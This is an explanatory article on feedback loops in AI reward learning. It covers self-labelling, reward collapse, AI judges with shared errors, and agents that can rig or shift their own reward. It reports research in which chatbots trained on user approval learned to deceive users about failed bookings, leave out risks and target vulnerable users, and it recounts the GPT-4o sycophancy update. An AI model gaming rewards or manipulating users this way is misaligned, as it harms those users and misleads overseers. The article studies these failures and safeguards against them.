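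Old comparisons become misleading when the judges' preferences change. If a developer rewrites the guidelines so that a 73% preference for detailed answers becomes a 73% preference for brief ones, pooling equal amounts of old and new data gives a reward gap of zero, which matches neither set of guidelines. The reweighting formula can't fix this, because it assumes that the judges' preferences stay the same and therefore cancel. Wolf and colleagues' gold reward model had the same preferences in all four rounds, so their results don't apply to this case. The developer should discard the comparisons that the new guidelines affect, or have people judge those pairs again.

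## What if the policy also supplies the labels?

Developers can have the policy label its own responses, so one model both writes an answer and determines whether it earns a reward. This makes labels very cheap, but it is the extreme case of endogeneity, because whatever leads the model to a wrong answer also tends to make it approve that answer. A reward model that updates itself on its own scores has at least learned from someone else's judgements first.

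### How a model can reward itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model judge its own responses. They first trained it on human-written responses and on 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest. After two such rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with people about which of two responses was better had risen from 78.7% to 81.7%.

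The model's responses had also more than doubled in length, which may have raised its win rates, since another AI model judged the responses. Its mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge, and they expected the gains to level off.

Questions with a definite answer allow simpler methods. *TTRL* (2025) samples 64 responses to a question, treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the responses that give it. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's confidence as the only reward. Its method, Intuitor, measures confidence by how far the model's probabilities for each next word are from uniform.

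### Why these errors don't average out

Take a majority vote. Let $m$ be the most common answer and $t$ the true one. A response $y$ receives a reward of 1 if its answer is $m$, but it deserves 1 only if its answer is $t$. When the vote is wrong, the error in the reward is therefore

$$\varepsilon(y) = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } y \text{ gives } m,\\ -1 & \text{if } y \text{ gives } t,\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

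Unlike a fresh error, this error depends entirely on the response. Random variation weakened the link between error and input in the flattery example, but nothing weakens it here, because the same probabilities that make the policy likely to write a response also make the vote likely to approve it. Random variation in the responses can't serve as an instrument either, because changing the response changes the error.

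### A question the model usually gets wrong

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote among 9 samples picks the wrong answer 73% of the time. This rises to 95% with 65 samples and 98% with 101.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes of a wrong vote. Variance from sampling can make the vote miss the model's most likely answer, but with two possible answers the chance of this is at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $p$ is the probability of that answer. If the most likely answer is itself wrong, the error is bias, and more samples make it more certain.

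He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what training does next. If the developer fully solves the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference, the favourite's share goes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each full update therefore multiplies the favourite's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table uses $\beta=1$, a strong penalty, and assumes enough samples that the vote always picks the favourite.

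| Full updates | Accuracy if the 60% answer is wrong | Accuracy if the 60% answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8% | 92% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

With $\beta=0.1$, one full update would raise the favourite's share to 99.997%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 100% if the favourite never changes and every step raises its share. In the case where the favourite is wrong, a batch of 64 samples drawn after five updates contains a correct answer only about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect judge would usually have no correct answer to reward.

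Self-labelling can still raise average accuracy. Suppose the model gives its most common answer to each question 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 70% of questions. Training then raises accuracy from 54% to 70% without adding any information about the correct answers. The untrained model could already have scored about 70% by taking a majority vote over many attempts at each question, and training teaches it to give the same answers in one attempt.

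This happened when He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct.

### Measuring the self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) measures three properties of such rewards. For $G$ responses to a question, let $r_i$ be the reward that response $i$ receives, $r_i^*$ the reward it deserves, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward it would get from its own policy's vote alone.

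- Noise is the average size of the error, $\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|$.
- Coupling is $1-\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|$, which equals 1 when the policy's own vote decides every reward.
- Skew is the ratio of total under-reward to total over-reward, minus the ratio expected if errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers. A negative value means too much over-reward.

Suppose a policy gives its favourite answer to each of two questions 60% of the time, and that answer is correct for the first question but wrong for the second. Pooling the rewards gives a noise of 0.5, a coupling of 1 and a skew of −0.33. When training raises both favourites to 100%, noise and coupling stay the same but skew falls to −1, because the policy no longer answers the second question correctly and the only remaining errors are rewards for wrong answers.

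To test how much each property matters, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers, corrupting the true rewards in controlled ways. Flipping rewards at random raised the noise, which slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. Flipping more rewards for wrong answers than for right ones, or the reverse, changed the skew but not the noise. Accuracy was higher when most errors under-rewarded right answers. Tying the rewards to the policy's current predictions helped on questions where the policy's majority answer was right and hurt on those where it was wrong.

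Over-reward is worse because it trains the model towards wrong answers, whereas under-reward mostly weakens training towards right ones. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the model on its own majority votes and used the true answers to correct some of the errors.

| Reward errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
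| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

These figures alone don't show that one over-reward does more harm than one under-reward, because majority voting may produce many more over-rewards. The experiment with constant noise is better evidence for that claim.

Their remedy, RLER, trains two or more copies of the model on different questions and pools their votes. When the vote is decisive, a response's reward depends mainly on whether it matches the winning answer. When the vote is split, the reward depends more on the answer's share of the vote, and fewer responses with the winning answer enter training. RLER then merges the copies into one model. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

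| Source of reward | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Verdicts of an AI judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Confidence (Intuitor) | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER with two copies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER closed about 60% of the gap between the best earlier method and training on true answers. On the arithmetic problems, four copies closed only about a third of the gap, reaching 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method and 93.2% for training on true answers. All the copies start as the same model, so they start with the same mistakes. The last column also shows a loss of variety, since every method without true answers left the model solving fewer problems in eight attempts than it could before training.

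### How long does the improvement last?

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first, it matched or beat a model trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. They tuned five kinds of self-reward, and nearly every setting eventually deteriorated. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model already trained on another model's reasoning did not collapse during the experiment.

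Accuracy can collapse, although the formula for a single question predicts that it will level off. One set of parameters answers all the questions, so a model can earn full reward by learning to give the same answer to every prompt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example from step 846 of majority-vote training on science questions. The model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel, and received full reward both times. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), too, the self-assigned reward jumped at about the time that accuracy on held-out tests collapsed.

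Confidence rewards fail in other ways. He et al. found that rewarding a response's total probability made answers very short, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), an entropy reward led to short responses at all three sampling temperatures tested.

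He and colleagues' model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Accuracy on other tests rose even when they chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The gain can't have come from learning those answers, so it probably came from strengthening correct preferences on other questions. Self-labelling is therefore safer for brief adaptation to a small set of problems than for long training on a large one.

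### Do judges from another model family help?

A judge from another company may not offer independent labels. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered without reasoning first, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then asked other models to judge the same answers.

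| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| First three, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

If the first three judges' errors had been unrelated, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. Requiring agreement helped less than that predicts. Training against the three-judge panel taught the policy to satisfy all three judges, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. Zhou made the policy's task artificially hard. When the policy could reason first, its accuracy was 84% and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9 points.

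Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's was much more effective than instructing it to recompute the answer. On a smaller sample, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% under the instruction. The judge could solve 93% of these problems when it reasoned, so its reasoning supplied information that the policy's quick answers lacked. In a related test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Using the resulting verdict as the training reward prevented the inflation but didn't raise the policy's accuracy. The approach also needs a capable judge. On programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became less reliable when it had to commit to an answer first.

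Judges can also tend to reject the same correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, the Llama model refused 98% of such questions that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it still answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss of correct answers, because the judges tended to reject the same ones.

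### What brings in outside information?

A program that checks answers can overturn a wrong majority. Suppose it passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 100 responses to the question include 60 with the same wrong answer and 40 with the correct one, 18 wrong and 36 correct responses pass, so the correct answer wins the vote. It would win with any checker that passes correct answers more than 1.5 times as often as wrong ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to weight votes in this way. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so a checker can help most on hard questions.

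Fixing the labels before training stops the policy from changing them as it learns, but adds no new information. Fixed labels still reward a wrong answer that started with 60% of the votes, but not an answer such as 0 that becomes popular later. Yue and Vance took 32 samples per question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the label if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of model and dataset, this method scored an average of just 0.2 points out of 100 below training on an answer key, and none of its 18 runs collapsed. The task suited the method because the model's own uncertainty is good evidence of when to abstain. One combination needed a threshold of 27 because the model was so overconfident, and finding the right threshold requires some labelled questions.

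Occasional human labels can therefore be useful even when there are too few to train on. With 100 randomly chosen answers, a developer can estimate accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect the 74-point gap in Zhou's experiment. Tan and colleagues gained 9 points by correcting a tenth of the over-rewards, which suggests that partial labelling can help training too. However, they picked a new random tenth at each step, which required the true answer to every question. Lambert attributes collapse mostly to unfiltered training on a single model's output, and recommends mixing in human data, using varied teachers and filtering for quality.

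### When checking is easier than answering

Self-labelling works best when a model can recognise a correct answer more reliably than it can produce one. Suppose the model approves correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. A full update on the expected reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{(a-b)/\beta}$, so accuracy rises whenever $a>b$, even if most of the model's initial answers are wrong. With $a=0.9$, $b=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, three updates raise accuracy from 40% to 84%, whereas labelling by majority vote lowers it to 3%.

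He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination takes search, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. They trained Qwen models on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy found ways to exploit them, then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to solving more than 80%. A model of the same size without instruction tuning succeeded with only one of two prompts for checking answers, so the method depends on the model following the checking instructions.

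The advantage can also shrink during training, because the policy learns to write wrong answers that pass the check. In Zhou's experiment, $a-b$ fell from 0.31 to 0.06 as the policy trained on its own verdicts. A developer can track both rates on a small set of questions with known answers and stop training when they get too close.

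## What if the policy changes the people who judge it?

Reading a policy's answers may change what the people who judge them prefer. If it does, the reward model estimates preferences that the policy has helped to form. This doesn't happen with a program that checks answers, because it works the same way however many it has checked.

Suppose that judges who have read only plain answers prefer a plain answer to a flattering one by a reward gap of 1, and that judges who have read only flattering answers prefer flattery by the same amount. In between, the gap in favour of flattery is $2q-1$, where $q$ is the share of flattering answers in what they have been reading. In each round, a developer measures this gap exactly and trains the policy with $\beta=0.2$, starting from a reference policy that flatters half the time. The next share is then

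$$q' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2q-1}{\beta}\right).$$

Two developers recruit judges from the same population. By chance, one starts by showing them 60% flattering answers and the other 40%.

| Round | First developer's share of flattering answers | Second developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

By the end, the first developer's judges prefer flattery by 0.99 points and the second developer's judges prefer plain answers by 0.99. Both reward models describe their own judges correctly, so the usual remedies change nothing. More comparisons only make each estimate more precise. Exploration adds pairs that contain both styles, but judges still choose between them according to their current taste. Using random variation in flattery as an instrument would only confirm that flattery wins 73% of the time in one loop and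 27% in the other.

In control terms, the judge is now a plant with memory, like the heated room. Engineers can estimate how such plants behave, so a developer could discover the rule $2q-1$ by randomly assigning judges to read different mixtures of answers. But the developer still wouldn't know from that rule which value of $q$ to aim for, because each value produces judges with different views on the question.

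### Learning processes that an agent can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already maximising it. The agent's actions and observations form a history, $h$. A learning process, $\rho$, gives the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that $R$ is the right reward function after that history.

The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, $\mu$, that the agent can discover but not alter. The history then matters only as evidence about those facts:

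$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments, and $\eta$ gives the probability of each reward function in a given environment. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy, $\pi$, can change the reward function it should expect to end up with:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking is the easier goal, so a child who learns to value it will earn a reward of 10, while one who learns to value medicine will earn 1. A child who wants the highest reward will therefore ask the mother. That choice determines the child's goal without teaching the child anything about which career is right.

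If asking the mother loses the child one point under either goal, the child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But asking the father would have scored higher under both goals, with 10 instead of 9 for a would-be banker and 1 instead of 0 for a would-be doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that riggable processes are exactly those open to this kind of loss. If a process is riggable, its reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to score lower than another policy on every reward function the agent might learn. No relabelling of an unriggable process has this effect.

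An agent can still abuse an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A second theorem is that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The theorem is only limited reassurance because the matching process may have strange goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

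Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. In a small simulation where both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary agent avoided asking either of them, stayed officially undecided and pursued the banker's money. It expected a score of 4.9 but earned −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent with the counterfactual goal earned 0.9.

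The drawback is that the developer must decide in advance what counts as evidence about the goal. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, but online RLHF is attractive largely because people can correct the reward model during training.

### Does a policy gain by changing its judges?

An RLHF policy has less incentive to influence its judges than the child has to choose a parent. The reward model usually scores each response as soon as the policy writes it, so the policy gets no extra reward if a response makes next month's judges easier to please. But this protection can fail even if no one changes the reward.

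*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a learning system's inputs that the system itself causes. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away. Either change may make the remaining users easier to predict. The incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the learner doesn't act on that incentive, which is usually what the developer wants.

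In one test by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The learner is supposed to consider only the present reward, so it should never cooperate. Simple learners passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, because the outer loop selected those whose earlier cooperation was now raising their reward.

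A learner can fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a learner that averaged the immediate reward following each action kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Such a learner tends to repeat its actions, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and gets credit for a reward that the previous action earned. At the extreme, where the learner always repeats its last action, cooperating seems to earn 0 and defecting −0.5, although cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5. Flattery got false credit in the same way when users were already generous, but here the learner's own past behaviour raised the reward.

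Both routes are possible in a chat product. If a policy has pleased a user for weeks, the user may rate today's reply highly partly because of earlier replies, but training will credit today's reply. A company that keeps the chatbot versions with the highest long-term engagement is also running an outer loop, even if it trains each version on single replies.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a type of article increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, recommenders with the outer loop predicted clicks more accurately and changed users' interests faster and further. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a weak system could look safe in testing. Krueger and colleagues built the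 shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a stronger training method can exploit it more.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's investment goes to its successor. This reduced cooperation to near its normal level in most versions of the game but didn't work well in the recommender.

Real recommenders have a similar incentive because they learn from clicks and other engagement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions that YouTube explored training for longer-term rewards partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks today but erodes users' trust later. But click records rarely show whether anyone's taste has changed. Suppose half of a site's users click on angry headlines 80% of the time and the other half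 20%. If four-fifths of the second group leave, the average click rate rises from 50% to 70%, just as it would if everyone had stayed and become 20 percentage points more likely to click. A reward model fitted to users' ratings can't distinguish these cases either, unless the developer follows the same people over time.

### Whose preferences should count?

Even a developer who could measure every change in taste would have to decide which tastes to serve. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Bob. At first, Bob would rate conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at 100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so converting Bob gives it a positive total from the third step onwards.

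They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a drawback in each.

| Preferences that count | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Manipulation can pay off even in a single step |
| Those the person starts with | The system may stop people from changing their minds |
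| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Those held at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Those held at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Immediate tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
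| Every set the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option they all accept |

The envelope in Armstrong and colleagues' thought experiment belongs in the fourth row. Standard RLHF resembles the second, according to Carroll and colleagues, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Serving people's initial preferences can also go wrong. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet, but helping him become one makes him hate it. Retraining the reward model at intervals doesn't necessarily free people from the system's influence either, because people whose tastes it has shaped may ask for more of the same. The first developer's judges would do this in every round after the third.

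Researchers also disagree about how far ahead a system should optimise. Krueger and colleagues favour short horizons, which leave a system no time to benefit from changing people. Others have pointed out that some influence, such as clickbait, increases reward immediately, and that a longer horizon can expose its later harms. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each side is right about some kinds of influence, so no single horizon removes every kind.

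Bob's original preferences seem to deserve more weight because conspiracy theories are false. But the same numbers could describe a student who hates having essays corrected until the corrections improve their writing, and most people would then favor the later preferences. No quantity of ratings can distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, as teachers and therapists already do. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this is possible, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

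### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when its reward comes from users. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, always using conversations with the latest version. The model started out behaving well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

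- When users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, it gave it.
- When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.
- When users expressed political views, it agreed strongly, however extreme the views were.

In the first setting, the team also tried making only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning users who rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and treated everyone else properly. To see why so few are enough, suppose harmful encouragement raises the rating by 1 from vulnerable users and lowers it by 1 from everyone else. Giving it to everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96, while giving it only to the vulnerable 2% raises the average by 0.02. Training therefore favours targeting the vulnerable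 users, and the average changes so little that a developer watching overall ratings would see nothing unusual.

Standard safety measures worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

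Only in the third setting does the chatbot change the person. It steers users into an action they then enjoy, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the failed booking, the judge's wishes stay the same, but the judge can't see what happened. The task was also easier in the simulation than in real life, because the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues call the third setting unrealistic.

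Later evidence from real people supports one link in the chain. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. People who heard the model argue for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the other group did, and reported more trust in AI. Training on these ratings would therefore have rewarded the misleading model. However, nobody trained a model on them, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy.

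### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a real product in which training on users' approval went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including fresher data, better use of memory from past conversations and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

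Before release, the update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

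The trial with users failed as a check because, like the new reward signal, it relied on users' short-term reactions. If users like agreement in the short run, they will reward it during training and approve it again before release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky, in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

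Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

The episode doesn't show that GPT-4o changed anyone's preferences. Users' existing liking for agreement would explain it, and the model was in general use for only a few days. OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed. It reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

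### How much can conversations change people?

The best measurement of gradual influence is in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

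These figures give a rough idea of when a loop like the one in the first example would run away. Let $k$ be the change in the judges' reward gap when a style goes from none of what they read to all of it. Near an even split, a small change in the gap changes the policy's share of that style by $1/(4\beta)$ times as much, so each round multiplies any imbalance by about

$$\frac{k}{4\beta}.$$

The example had $k=2$ and $\beta=0.2$, which gives a multiplier of 2.5, so a small imbalance grew. An influence that moves judges from 50% to 51% has a $k$ of 0.04, so with $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is 0.1 and the imbalance dies out. At the same $\beta$, an influence that moves them from 50% to 71% has a $k$ of 0.90 and a multiplier of 2.2, so the imbalance grows. This is only an illustration, because opinions on economic policy may be easier or harder to change than tastes in answers.

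How much a policy changes its judges depends heavily on whether it is trying to persuade them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were better than champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing minds in conversation. The evidence on models that aren't trying to persuade is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary informational chats had no measurable effect on political views. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a model that wasn't told to take a side shifted opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, about as much as one of the two deliberately persuasive versions.

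Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to influence users because it improved their ratings, even though they had no instruction to persuade anyone. Most RLHF policies get no such instruction either, and they could learn the same behavior. A small effect from today's ordinary chatbots is therefore weak evidence about a policy after many rounds of training on approval. Velez and colleagues fixed their chatbot's strategy in advance, so their result doesn't cover a policy that learns which arguments work.

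### Changing judges on purpose

Developers sometimes want to influence their judges. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to make people's choices fit the formula that a reward-learning algorithm assumes. They showed people the quantities in the formula, trained them to apply it, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects.

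They aimed to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want, much as written guidelines do for annotators. This could reduce misspecification. For example, judges who prefer A to B and B to C but are split between A and C could learn to choose consistently, and the Bradley-Terry model would then fit them. However, a better fit doesn't show that the consistent choices are closer to what the judges wanted. Their hesitation between A and C may have reflected a real preference that the model couldn't express. A developer could check by asking the judges, some time after the training, which of the resulting policies they would rather use.

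### Safeguards

A developer can check for this influence by showing the same pairs of answers to its regular judges and to new judges who haven't used the policy. In the first example, this would expose the problem immediately, because new judges who had read only plain answers would prefer plain answers by 1 point, while the first developer's regular judges preferred flattery by 0.99. Smaller influences are much harder to detect. If each person gives one judgement, a developer needs about 39,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 51%, but only about 80 for a shift from 50% to 71%. New judges also can't guard against an answer that persuades or deceives them as they read it, and they may lack something useful that the regular judges have learned, such as how to spot a subtle error in a long proof.

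Asking for ratings after the consequences are known works well against hidden failures. If a chatbot falsely claims to have booked a flight, the traveller will have found out at the airport and won't rate it highly. Delay works less well against persuasion, which can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Training on delayed ratings may even favour lasting influence, since influence that has faded no longer raises the ratings. Waiting for ratings also slows down a developer that retrains as often as Cursor does.

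A developer can measure the policy's influence by randomly keeping some users, called a holdout group, on an older or less personalised version, then asking both groups to judge the same pairs of answers. Because the groups are assigned at random, the difference between their judgments measures that influence. Velez and colleagues used this design. It also estimates what people would have preferred without the new policy, which is the counterfactual in the envelope example. The comparison goes wrong if dissatisfied users leave one group more often than the other, so the developer has to follow up with those who leave. Friends in different groups may also influence each other, which makes the policy's influence look smaller than it is.

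Comparison with a holdout group can't show whether a change in taste is an improvement. If people who use a tutoring program come to prefer hints to finished answers, the comparison will show the same kind of difference that flattery would produce. One reasonable approach is to train on the holdout group's preferences by default, and switch to the influenced preferences only where there is evidence from outside the ratings, such as better exam results. This delays some real improvements, but it prevents the policy from being rewarded just for making people easier to please.
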